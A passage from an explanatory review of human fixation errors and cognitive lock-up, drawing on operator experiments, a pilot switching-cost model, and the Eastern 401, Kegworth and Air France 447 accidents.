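Woods, Pople and Roth summarize the diagnosis times as 4.5 to 20 minutes, but this understates the delay. The 4.5-minute figure is counted from when the crew recognized that the shutdown was abnormal, which had already taken at least five minutes. Three pairs of control-room instructors later tried the version with the seal leak and needed 13, 17 and 18 minutes from the shutdown. The groups were too small, and the two versions too different, to show how much of the delay the seal leak caused.

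The program is weaker evidence than the crews. Its developers knew how operators had behaved in these events and gave it knowledge mainly about this kind of fault, so its plausible behaviour is not surprising. It is useful because it makes the reasoning explicit enough to see where a small change in knowledge matters. Woods and colleagues cite a further paper, by Roth, Woods and Pople (1992), as an analysis of performance in garden-path incidents. The event with the broken tube is only partly a garden path, though. Its first signs suggested a normal shutdown, but the main difficulty was that the strongest cue to the right diagnosis was missing.

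### How one thing masks another

If operators investigate only what their current account doesn't explain, they can miss a fault whose effects are too small to notice or seem to have another cause. Most forms of masking hide a fault in one of these two ways.

Automatic control can keep a fault's effects small. For example, a thermostat can hide an open window by turning up the heating, so the room starts to get cold only after the heating reaches full power. Someone who looks only at the temperature will think the problem has just begun and will probably look for a recent cause, but the heating's rising output was evidence of it earlier. Pumps that add water to a reactor's coolant can hide a leak in the same way. Most of the crews with the broken tube became suspicious when pressure and level kept falling even though these pumps were running at full capacity or the emergency injection was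 on.

Two faults can cancel each other out. If a tank has a leak and its inlet valve is also stuck open, the level may stay constant, and an operator who watches only the level will see nothing wrong. If the operator then repairs the valve, the level begins to fall, and the repair looks like the cause.

Two faults can also push a reading in the same direction, as the broken tube and the leaking seals did. The operator then sees one large effect and may attribute all of it to one fault. A fault may also cut off the evidence for another without having a similar effect on the process, as the power failure did when it silenced the radiation alarm.

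The operator's own actions can produce a symptom or hide one. The crews were pumping water into the steam generators, so a rising level did not at first look like a sign of a leak. One crew stopped the flow to all the steam generators and watched whether any kept filling. In the infusion-device incident, the treatment for low blood pressure counteracted the hidden cause of the low pressure. An action can also seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Before the 1989 air crash at Kegworth in England, the vibration eased after the crew throttled back the healthy engine.

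Displays mask a fault when they present a command or an inference as if it were a measurement. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island reflected a command, and the infusion device's alarm reflected an inference. Checking such a display again is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it shows the same wrong reading every time. Repeated checks may make an operator more confident, but they add no evidence. Further evidence has to come from a measurement that reaches the operator by another route.

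Operators can mistake signs of a new, serious defect for those of a known minor one, as when the Three Mile Island crew attributed the hot drain pipe to an old leak. Such an explanation is tempting because it is partly true. The leaking seals in the simulation were also real, but the program had a limit on how much they could explain, which an operator may lack. An operator who asks how hot an old leak should make the pipe, and not just whether it would make it hot, may notice that the reading is too high.

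Familiarity with a system can make this worse. Stanton reports Moray's suggestion that operators who know a system well are less likely to discover an abnormal state, because they predict its readings from experience and do not look closely at the current values. If a defect has been present for months, they come to predict its effects on the readings too.

### False alarms and the search for a single cause

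False alarms prolong garden-path problems even for someone who reasons perfectly. An alarm's value as evidence depends on how often it sounds both with and without a fault. In another invented example, an alarm sounds in 90 percent of cases of fault B but also, falsely, in 45 percent of cases of fault A. Each alarm then favors B by only 2:1, like the later cues in the example above, and five independent alarms would be needed to overturn the early diagnosis. If the false alarm rate fell to 9 percent, each alarm would favor B by 10:1 and two would be enough.

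Operators who hear many false alarms also get used to dismissing them one at a time, the habit that kept the third operator from ever switching. Dismissing an alarm is sometimes right, but a false alarm can look the same as a genuine one when it arrives.

Even a genuine alarm may have several possible causes. In Stanton's example, an alarm for an overheated pump might mean that the pump is faulty, the tank supplying it is empty, the pipe is blocked or leaking, or a valve is closed. Operators can check only the causes that come to mind, and an operator who already has a diagnosis will probably think first of the cause that fits it.

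People also tend to look for one cause that explains everything. Woods and colleagues list choosing between a single cause and several among the processes that may lead to fixation. The computer program also looked for a single cause. When pressure and level both fell, it assumed a common cause, which saved it from considering many combinations of unrelated faults, and correctly concluded that there was a break in the coolant system.

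The opposite preference is also risky. In the second heart case, two students misread a murmur as a sign of a narrowed valve. To make this fit the other findings, each proposed a combination of several diseases, but the patient had only one. One student's combination was so severe that an untreated child would have been unlikely to live to the age of five, yet this patient had.

A single cause is usually the better guess when faults are independent. If each of two faults begins on one day in a thousand, both will begin on the same day only once in a million days. But faults in a connected system are often not independent. In the simulated plant, a leak in the pump seals was a plausible result of the power failure, because the pumps that normally send water through the seals had stopped. Once operators have found one fault, a second may therefore be much more likely, but the first already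 seems to explain the symptoms.

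## Why do people stay with one fault while a worse one develops?

In some experiments, participants saw a more urgent problem appear and still finished the one they were working on. Researchers have attributed this to limited mental capacity, failure to monitor, the time and effort needed to switch, the effort already put into the first task, and the urge to complete a task that is nearly finished. The last explanation has the best experimental support, although the other factors probably matter in some situations. Most of the evidence comes from students working alone on simple simulations.

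### Two faults at once

Moray and Rotenberg's participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic system, in which fluid carries heat between components as in a power plant. In one scenario, a fault occurred in one of the four subsystems. In another, a second fault began in a different subsystem before the participant could have dealt with the first. The faults had to overlap because, as Mioch and colleagues point out, lock-up does not occur when people can do all their tasks one after another. Participants were slow to turn to the second fault, and Moray and Rotenberg thought this was because people can process only a limited amount of information.

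The same delay could also occur if a participant had not looked at the second subsystem, or had noticed its fault but decided to finish dealing with the first one.

A Dutch group then tried a task in which participants could deal with an extra fault easily. Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel (1994), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, asked 24 second-year students at a maritime institute to supervise a ship's navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo systems. All four ran automatically until something went wrong. The students then had to request information and diagnose the cause before they could apply the right correction. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem failed.

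The journal article that followed, by Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996), describes the low-effort option of stabilizing a subsystem that had developed an additional fault, which would give participants more time for diagnosis. The surgical team in the infusion-device incident similarly gained time by treating the patient's blood pressure. But most participants did not stabilize the subsystem and worked through the disturbances one by one. They also stopped monitoring the rest of the ship while they were diagnosing a fault. Participants differed widely in strategy and in how well they reasoned.

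Limited capacity alone does not easily explain why the students did not use the option to stabilize a subsystem, since that probably took less thought than diagnosing it. But students who had stopped watching the other subsystems may not have known that anything needed stabilizing, so failure to monitor remained a possible explanation.

Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, observed the same one-at-a-time approach among 39 maritime students when some disturbances were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked each subsystem and made them slower to solve problems. The researchers called the students' approach "tunnel vision" and considered it one reason they coped poorly with faults that spread.

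### Fires on a ship

In *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Meij (2004) tried to separate the explanations. Participants watched for fires on a simulated ship. They clicked on a fire to show that they had detected it, then worked out how urgent it was and how to treat it. A second fire could start while the first was still burning, and they had to decide which to fight.

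Meij tested the capacity explanation by making the first fire harder to diagnose and varying whether the second fire started during or after that diagnosis. If people lock up because they have no spare mental capacity, a harder diagnosis should make lock-up worse, but it had no effect. Failure to monitor did not explain the results either, because participants detected the second fire but left it burning until they had put out the first.

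Lock-up became much less common when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks, but it did not disappear. Meij concluded that participants' decisions were biased, because they would leave the first fire only when the drawbacks were disproportionately small. Lieberman, Amir and Carmon (2023), in *The entrenchment effect*, describe similar behavior outside emergencies. People passed up chances to switch to a task they preferred, although switching had almost no drawbacks.

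Mioch and colleagues summarize the thesis as showing that both prior investment and the time needed to complete a task make lock-up more likely. *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (Schreuder and Mioch, 2011) gives a fuller account, in which the effect of investment depended on how much work was left. Participants who had invested a lot tended to stay if they were nearly finished and to leave if they still had far to go. A simple sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, should have kept both groups at the first fire.

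Earlier studies disagreed about whether there is a sunk-cost effect for mental effort, but newer research supports one. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 36 and 89 people. Participants decided whether to solve a demanding arithmetic problem for an imaginary project with a 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of success. Some projects then required a second problem. Participants were more willing to continue a project than to start one with the same difficulty and odds. When the second problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the first had been hard than if it had been easier.

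Participants reached the second decision only if they had agreed to the first, so some of the difference may reflect how willing they were to work at that moment. The experiments also had no second task that grew worse while participants continued the first. They show that effort already spent can make people carry on, but not that it would keep them from responding to an emergency.

### How much difference does being nearly finished make?

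Schreuder and Mioch tested nearness to completion directly, using a version of the fire task with 46 participants, mostly students and research staff. To choose the right treatment for a fire, participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone was injured or whether oil was burning. After each question, the screen froze for four seconds if the fire was normal and one second if it was urgent. Participants earned one point for saving the ship from a normal fire and lost one for failing. For an urgent fire, they earned or lost three. The highest scorer won 20 euros.

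In the eight test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out after the participant had asked either one or three questions about a normal fire. The researchers mixed in 17 other scenarios to hide the pattern from participants. They also varied the time pressure by allowing either 55 seconds for the normal fire, which was plenty, or 20 to 25 seconds, which was barely enough. Participants could see this limit but not the one for the urgent fire. Anyone who finished the normal fire first would lose the urgent one.

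Participants finished dealing with the normal fire first in 43 percent of scenarios when they had asked three questions, compared with 11 percent when they had asked only one. On average, they took 5.9 seconds to turn to the urgent fire after three questions and 4.1 seconds after one. They had responded to the normal fire in only 1.1 seconds, but the freezing screen may partly explain why they were slower to turn to the urgent one.

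Time pressure made no significant difference to lock-up, though Singh's review reports in one passage that it increased lock-up and in another that it did not. The lack of a difference is surprising, because the scoring gave participants a better reason to stay when time was short. With 55 seconds available, they could put out the urgent fire and then return to the normal one, for four points. Finishing the normal fire first could not earn more and might lose them the urgent one.

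The choice was harder for someone who was nearly finished and short of time. Switching meant saving the urgent fire and losing the normal one, for two points. Staying would bring four points if there was time to save both, and minus two if the urgent fire burned out of control. A participant who put the chance of saving both at *p* would expect 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from staying. This is more than two if *p* is above two-thirds, so a confident participant could have had a good reason to stay. Since lock-up was no more common in these scenarios, calculated risk-taking probably wasn't the main cause.

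The experiment does not fully separate nearness to completion from invested effort, because participants who had asked three questions had also done more work. However, Meij found that people tended to leave when they had invested a lot but were far from finished. Together, the two studies suggest that the amount of work remaining matters most and that invested effort strengthens its effect.

Slow reactions cannot explain why people finished the whole of the first task. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter in a National Research Council book about sudden changes in workload, reviews laboratory research showing that people typically take 200 to 400 milliseconds to stop what they are doing, even when the action is complex or highly practiced. The chapter also notes that laboratory participants rarely have to resume the interrupted task, whereas operators often do. Having to remember where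 they were makes switching harder for operators, probably more so in a half-finished diagnosis than in a fire with one question left.

Staying with the first fault can also be the right choice. If an operator needs five more seconds to close a valve and the new fault will take ten minutes to do any damage, switching immediately gains little. But the operator may not know how soon the second fault will do harm, and what seems to be the last step on the first may take much longer than expected.

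### A formula for the cost of switching

Mioch and colleagues built lock-up into a computer model of a pilot, so that designers could look for cockpit situations likely to cause it. The model gives each goal, such as watching a storm or handling an engine failure, a priority based on an expert's judgment. A goal's priority rises while it waits. The simulated pilot drops the current goal only when another goal's priority exceeds the current one's by more than a switching cost:

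switching cost = start value × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time a task requires divided by the time available. A task that takes 25 seconds and must be finished within 100 has a time pressure of 0.25. The model treats any value below 0.75 as zero, because people seem to cope well until they need about three-quarters of the available time. The number of active goals includes the current one.

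Suppose the start value is 2 and the current goal has a priority of 5. With two active goals and a time pressure of 0.5, the switching cost is 2 × (0 + 2) = 4, so a rival goal's priority must exceed 9. With four active goals and a time pressure of 0.9, the switching cost is 2 × (0.9 + 4) = 9.8, so the rival's priority must exceed 14.8.

| Active goals | Time pressure | Switching cost | A rival's priority must exceed |
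|---|---|---|---|
| 1 before a rival appears | 0.5 | 2 | no rival yet |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 14.8 |

Most of the increase comes from the two additional goals, which raise the threshold by 4 points, while the higher time pressure adds 1.8. Since priorities rise over time, the higher threshold delays a switch but need not prevent it. If the rival goal starts at a priority of 6 and gains one point every ten seconds, it will pass a threshold of 9 after 30 seconds and a threshold of 14.8 after 88 seconds. The simulated pilot may recognize the engine failure immediately but keep watching the storm until then.

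The formula leaves out nearness to completion, the factor with the best experimental support, and may even predict the opposite of its effect. A person with 25 seconds of work left and 30 seconds to do it is under a time pressure of 0.83. After 20 seconds of steady work, five seconds of work and ten seconds of time remain, so the pressure has fallen to 0.5 and no longer counts. If the model updates the remaining work in this way, the simulated pilot will switch more readily near the end of a task, whereas participants in the fire experiment switched less readily.

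*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) models switching without a fixed barrier of this kind. Its simulated driver divides visual attention between the road and a search task inside the car, alternating about every two seconds. The expected value of driving falls sharply while the driver looks away, until it is worth looking back at the road. This resembles the rising priorities in the pilot model, but it depends on the driver knowing that the neglected task is getting worse. An operator who has not noticed a second fault, or who underestimates how quickly it is developing, may feel no need to switch.

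### Did anyone validate the formula?

None of the published experiments discussed here confirmed the formula itself, and the evidence on its two factors is mixed. In 2010, Mioch and colleagues were still evaluating their chosen values in laboratory and simulator experiments.

The fire experiment counts against a role for time pressure, at least where a task has a fixed deadline. It had no more than two fires at a time, so it did not test whether the number of goals matters. Schreuder and Mioch also describe 2006 experiments by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, in which participants handled emergencies on a ship. When the work became overwhelming, participants no longer knew what to do, but instead of locking up, they switched between tasks much more often than the best strategy required. This counts against the idea that a heavy workload is enough to keep people on one task.

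Pilots in a realistic flight simulator behaved more as the model would predict. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) reports an experiment in which 16 pilots worked under different levels of time pressure and with different numbers of tasks. The researchers measured how long each pilot took to start a new, high-priority task. They concluded that time pressure, the number of tasks and the effort these required appeared to make lock-up more likely, but only partly explained it. This supports including the two factors in the model, but it doesn't support the 0.75 cutoff or adding the factors together in this way.

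Singh recounts the example of a pilot watching a thunderstorm, which came from a simulation that used this kind of switching cost. The example illustrates how the model works but is not independent evidence that real pilots behave that way.

Capacity may therefore matter more in realistic work than Meij's results suggest. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025) supports this with a model of people who had to keep up with one task while remembering to respond to particular events. High time pressure could make them less able to detect and respond to rare but critical events. But having to stay flexible hurt their performance on the main task, because they paid less attention to it. So an operator who keeps checking for a second fault may take longer to fix the first.

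### Does stress make people persist?

Stress might also keep people on the wrong task. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues review research on perseveration, which means continuing an action or strategy after it has stopped being appropriate. The term covers fixation errors, cognitive lock-up and simple repetition. They argue that stress can temporarily make a healthy person behave somewhat like a patient with damage to the front of the brain.

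Their explanation centers on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people hold information in mind, suppress habitual responses and change strategy. Activity there can fall when levels of the chemical messengers dopamine and norepinephrine are too low, as in a dull monitoring job, or too high, as in an emergency. People then rely more on automatic responses, which are fast but inflexible.

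In one brain-imaging experiment they review, participants decided whether to land an aircraft in a simplified task. They took more risks when money was at stake, and those who persisted in landing had less activity in this region on the right side of the brain. In another experiment, pilots who made more errors in a card-sorting test with changing rules were more likely to continue a landing in bad weather.

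This evidence is suggestive, but it mostly concerns people who continued with a poor plan and does not show them neglecting a second fault. Some of the results are correlations, so the reduced brain activity might accompany the decision to persist without causing it. Under the theory, either high or low workload can cause perseveration, so an experiment can test it only if researchers specify in advance what counts as too high or too low.

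Dehais and colleagues also consider the simpler possibility that people under heavy load do not notice the cue that should make them switch. Someone absorbed in a demanding visual task can miss a clearly audible alarm. In a brain-imaging experiment with a flying task, connections to the brain's hearing areas were weaker when participants missed sounds. Missed alarms bear more directly on lock-up, because an operator who never becomes aware of an alarm about a second fault cannot switch in response to it.

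It may also help explain why the Dutch experiments disagreed about monitoring. The fires in Meij's task appeared as new events on a single display, and participants clicked on each one to show they had seen it. Kerstholt and colleagues had students divide their attention among four subsystems, and the students neglected the ones they weren't working on. Failure to monitor is probably an important cause of lock-up when operators have to look for a second fault, and it may have led to the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. But people can also detect a second fault and knowingly leave it for later.

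### From students to expert crews

Recent experiments on supervising several machines are relevant to lock-up but have not measured it directly. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) examined hazard awareness and workload in 18 people who watched for hazards around a ground vehicle with eight other vehicles nearby and around a drone with 14 others. Participants only had to observe and report, so they never had to abandon one repair for another.

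*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) has a design closer to what a test of lock-up would need. One person supervised two ground vehicles that mostly drove themselves, and the researchers arranged for both to need help at the same moment, but they did this to compare ways of reviewing a training session. In a test of lock-up, the second request would arrive while the person was already dealing with the first, and it would be clearly more urgent. Someone supervising several engagements at once could also have to choose between staying with one problem and switching to a more urgent one.

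Even a well-designed task of this kind would leave out much of what expert crews do. In the fire experiment, a special symbol marked the urgent fire, and participants could see from the points how much more it mattered. Crews usually have to diagnose a second fault, at least roughly, to know that it is worse. If they misjudge its priority, they may be slow to switch for that reason alone, without any special attachment to the first task.

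The ship's subsystems in the 1994 experiment were also independent, so participants could consider each fault separately. In a real plant, one fault may be causing the other, and finishing the first repair can be the quickest way to deal with both. A crew can also divide the work, unlike a student alone at a laptop.

Experts may be less prone to lock-up because they know the system and have practiced setting priorities. Kerstholt and Passenier suggested that people who understand how subsystems affect one another are less likely to lock up. Participants in the fire experiment improved with very little practice, finishing work on the wrong fire in 34 percent of scenarios the first time and 21 percent the second. But being close to finishing still had a clear effect on the second attempt, so experience may not remove it. Experts could also be more in the habit of finishing what they start.

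Schreuder and Mioch argue that their results apply to people in general, because lock-up appeared in a simple, well-defined problem that needed no special skill. Their results show that lock-up does not require a complex plant or an unusual person, but not that it is equally common everywhere. The researchers who tested the 16 pilots noted that lock-up is difficult to study because it is rarely observable. The 43 percent rate among people fighting simulated fires is therefore a poor guide to how often professional crews will neglect a worse fault.

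Accident reports involve real crews but are poor at separating causes. *Strategic Task Management* points out that a report may show that a crew neglected the more urgent task without establishing whether training, stress, cockpit design or procedures were responsible.

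## How have flight crews held on to a wrong diagnosis?

The clearest case is the 1989 crash near Kegworth in England. The pilots throttled back a healthy engine, and because the trouble then seemed to stop, they relied on the damaged one for more than 18 minutes. Two other famous crashes involved different problems. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice they were descending. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 may never have settled on a diagnosis at all.

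Flight recorders make these accidents unusually well documented. Investigators know almost to the second what the pilots said and did, but they have to infer what the pilots were thinking.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 and the burned-out light

On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose gear is down and locked did not come on. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the crew broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet. The captain then told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot.

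The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the second officer to the bay below the cockpit to look at the gear through an optical sight. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

About five minutes before the crash, the autopilot stopped holding the altitude and began holding only the angle of the nose. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the control column by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer. No alarm accompanied the change, but a light on the panel and the letters "ALT" on the pilots' displays went out. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and nobody responded for 30 seconds. Then, 160 seconds before the crash, one or both pilots began reducing power. The investigators believed this was deliberate, because the aircraft was flying faster than the crew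 wanted. A pilot who trusted the autopilot to hold the altitude could have made this correction by looking only at the airspeed.

The aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet below the selected altitude, but nobody commented on it. About a minute later, a controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" He didn't mention the altitude. The display sometimes showed wrong figures for up to three sweeps, and he was handling five other flights. The crew replied that they would like to turn back to the airport, which reassured him. About 20 seconds later, the first officer asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" The aircraft hit the Everglades five seconds after that. Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more died later. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft except the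 light's two burned-out bulbs.

This was cognitive lock-up in that the crew stayed with a minor fault and neglected a much more urgent problem. Overload does not explain it well. The aircraft had left New York with about twice the fuel it needed for the trip, so the light was not urgent, and there were enough people in the cockpit for one pilot to watch the instruments. The NTSB faulted the captain for not making sure that someone was watching them.

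But Singh is also right to object that the crew failed to detect the descent. They never decided to attend to the light instead of the altitude, and the captain reacted as soon as the first officer raised the question. They were more like the maritime students who stopped monitoring the rest of the ship than Meij's participants, who saw a second fire and left it burning. The crew still believed they were at 2,000 feet because they weren't looking at the evidence against it, and they do not seem to have explained any of it away.

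### Kegworth and the wrong engine

On the evening of January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine surged, meaning that the airflow through it repeatedly broke down, and the aircraft shuddered. Both pilots smelled burning, and the captain also saw smoke. Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, reconstructed the flight from the recorders and the accounts of survivors, including both pilots.

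The captain took over the controls, disengaged the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one." The captain told him to throttle it back, only 19 seconds after the vibration began.

Nobody knows why the first officer chose the right-hand engine, and he could not remember afterwards what he had seen. The left engine's readings were swinging widely but were fairly stable for one six-second period, and he may have looked at them then. The captain later explained that he had thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from the right-hand engine. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in so short a time and thinks the captain probably just accepted the first officer's answer. The pilots' later accounts are weaker evidence than the recordings, because people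 can sincerely give reasons that played little part in their decisions.

The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the crew closing the right throttle. To close it, they had first disengaged the autothrottle, which adjusts the power of both engines automatically. Trimble concluded that disengaging the autothrottle most probably stopped the left engine from surging, but the crew thought closing the right throttle had stopped the shuddering.

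The captain ordered the first officer to shut the right engine down, but then decided to wait, saying it seemed to be running all right. Radio calls took up much of the next minute. The first officer shut the engine down 2 minutes and 7 seconds after the vibration began, and the remaining smoke and smell cleared from the cockpit. The captain later said this finally convinced him he had done the right thing.

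### Why the coincidence was so convincing

Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004), in *When mental models go wrong*, use the Kegworth accident to illustrate a general error. When two events in a row happen as an operator expects, the operator takes this as proof that they understand the situation, but the events may have happened together for some other reason. The pilots expected the shuddering to stop when they throttled back the engine they believed was faulty, and it did.

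We can illustrate with invented numbers how strong this evidence must have seemed. Suppose the pilots had no idea at first which engine was at fault, so the odds were 1:1. Suppose also that closing the right engine's throttle would stop the shuddering nine times in ten if that engine were at fault, but only one time in 20, by chance, if the left engine were. Once the shuddering stopped, the odds would be 18:1 that the right engine was at fault.

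But if disengaging the autothrottle calms a surging left engine half the time, the same observation favors the right engine as the faulty one by only 1.8:1. Pilots who did not know about this effect had good reason to be confident.

The clearing smoke could mislead the crew further. If they treated it as a second, independent sign of the same strength, the odds would rise from 18:1 to 324:1. But damaged engines of this type can produce smoke when their blade tips rub against the surrounding seals. If the smoke cleared because the left engine had stopped surging, it had largely the same cause as the first sign and added little evidence.

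Trimble points out that throttling back the right engine would have been a reasonable first step if the instruments had given no clear answer. The captain could then have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the source of the vibration. The crew gave up this test when they shut the right engine down. They had already lost the chance to compare the two engines' readings under normal power when they closed the right throttle.

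Besnard and colleagues' argument fits the captain's account of what convinced him. But one accident isn't enough to establish how often such coincidences mislead pilots, or whether this crew would have reconsidered if the smoke had lingered.

### The chances to reconsider

The most direct evidence against the diagnosis was the left engine's vibration gauge, which went to its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. Neither pilot seems to have noticed. The pointer was a small lit segment at the edge of a small dial, easy to confuse with a nearby display of the same color. The captain also seems to have known that older vibration gauges were unreliable, and his training on the 737 had not taught him that newer ones were much better. Many passengers could still feel vibration after the shuddering stopped.

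Many passengers and three flight attendants saw flames or sparks coming from the left engine. When the captain announced trouble with the right engine, many of these passengers were puzzled, but none of them told the cabin crew. The three attendants said later that they had not heard him say "right".

About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain started to review what had happened. He said, "Now what indications did we actually get," and mentioned the vibration and the smoke. Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a clearance to descend and a change of radio frequency. The first officer, who had already spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to program the flight computer for the new airport, then started the approach checklist. More radio calls interrupted the checklist, and the captain never resumed his review.

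The interruption probably mattered less than it seems to in hindsight. More than 11 minutes remained before the left engine failed, and in that time the captain did not resume the review, re-engage the autopilot or ask for a quieter radio frequency. Trimble takes his failure to resume the review as a sign that he was still confident. By then the vibration reading had fallen and no other instrument indicated damage, so the pilots would have had to remember what the instruments had shown in the first few seconds to get the right answer. They had a much better chance of getting it in the first three minutes.

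The crew had one more cue about four and a half minutes before the crash. The captain increased power on the left engine to level the aircraft, and the vibration returned to its maximum. Neither pilot commented on it. The engine had delivered the power he wanted, which must have seemed to further confirm that it was sound. The left engine failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and the crew could not restart the right engine in time. Forty-seven of the 126 people on board died.

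Kegworth meets most of the criteria for a fixation error that Woods and colleagues set out. The crew persisted with their diagnosis, had opportunities to revise it, and interpreted later events in light of what had just happened. The initial mistake fits less well, because the instruments would have shown that the left engine was the faulty one if the pilots had studied them for longer. Trimble blames that mistake on haste. The fixation came afterwards, when the problem seemed to be fixed and the crew took this as confirmation of their guess.

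### Did the crew of Air France 447 ever reach a diagnosis?

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and in cloud. Less than four and a half minutes later it hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

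The copilots' first assessment was correct but incomplete. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said, "we've lost the speeds". His colleague also noticed that something was wrong with the speed display. But neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The aircraft displayed a rapid series of messages about the consequences of the failure, none of which identified its cause. The simulator session where they had practiced this problem a few months earlier had not included such messages.

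Meanwhile the copilot who was flying had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. It then began to stall, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

The flying copilot's actions were contradictory. He applied full thrust, which suggests he was responding to the stall warning, but he kept raising the nose. Less than a minute later he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the thrust to idle. The BEA thinks he may have feared the aircraft was flying too fast. The stall made it shake, and pilots often wrongly associate shaking with excessive speed. One of the messages also gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA concluded that he was trying to counter both a stall and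 excessive speed at the same time.

The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who did not understand this could easily have thought lowering the nose was a mistake, but nothing the crew said shows that any of them thought so.

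The captain returned to the cockpit about when the continuous warning stopped. He had a fresh viewpoint but had missed the events that would have explained what he saw. The copilots told him they had lost control and had "tried everything". He did not identify the stall either.

It seems more likely that the crew never had a stable diagnosis than that they held on to a wrong one. They said openly that they did not understand what was happening, which people with a firm diagnosis rarely do. This could still be called a fixation error if the flying copilot believed throughout that the aircraft was too fast, since he would have failed to revise that belief despite a loud warning. The BEA also suggests that he may have believed the aircraft could not stall. Many pilots believe this because the flight computers normally prevent a stall, but the blocked probes had disabled that protection. The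 evidence for either belief is a few ambiguous remarks and control movements. The nearest of the three patterns of fixation is "everything but that", although the crew hardly voiced any hypotheses.

### What pilots do outside famous accidents

Investigators write long reports mainly about flights that end badly, so these reports can't show how often crews make the same initial mistake and recover. The BEA partly filled this gap by looking at earlier events in which crews lost their speed indications while cruising. It found that those crews, like the Air France crew, tended not to apply the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed and often doubted the stall warning. These responses were therefore not unusual, and they can't by themselves explain why the Air France flight crashed.

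When no checklist fits, pilots have to rely on the other resources that Carim and colleagues describe, which is harder when time is short. The Kegworth crew's manual, for example, had no guidance for vibration and smoke occurring together. The researchers' model does not measure how often crews misdiagnose anomalies or how long they hold on to a wrong diagnosis.

Experiments can isolate the effect of surprise. In *Responding to an Unexpected In-Flight Event* (2020), Lana Kinney and David O'Hare tested 22 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military, in a simulator. The pilots had between 15 and 2,050 flight hours. Each flew seven test flights, two with an engine failure and two with a stall. They had advance warning of only one engine failure and one stall. Dolan (2020), in *Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot’s cockpit*, also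 describes results from Kinney's master's thesis.

Nobody crashed after the expected engine failure, but only 54.5 percent of the pilots landed safely after the unexpected one. The unexpected failure also raised their heart rates and widened their pupils more than the expected one did, and they spent less time looking at the flight instruments and more time looking outside. Pilots who landed safely tended to spend more time looking at the airspeed indicator, altimeter and attitude display than those who crashed.

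In the unexpected stall, by contrast, pilots spent more time looking at the instruments. Even so, 30.8 percent wrongly reduced power and 38 percent failed to lower the nose. In the expected stall, they had all lowered the nose and none had reduced power. Those who reduced power had looked at the instruments for longer, so they may have noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it. Those who did not lower the nose had spent less time looking at the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator, and may not have realized at first that anything was wrong.

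The stall percentages probably come from a group smaller than the full 22 pilots, because 30.8 percent of 22 is not a whole number, whereas 30.8 and 38 percent match 4 and 5 out of 13. The link between gaze and safe landings is only a correlation, since better pilots may both look in the right places and land well. Most importantly, the experiment tested pilots' first response to a surprise. It did not give them a wrong diagnosis and then measure how much contrary evidence they needed to abandon it. It helps explain how a crew might choose the wrong engine, but not why they would still believe in that choice a quarter of an hour later.

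Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports David Woods's observation that pilots tend to respond faster to an abnormal event in a simulator than in flight. A response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft. In eight real rejected takeoffs, in which the crew stopped the aircraft on the runway, the pilots took 4.1 to 9.2 seconds to react.

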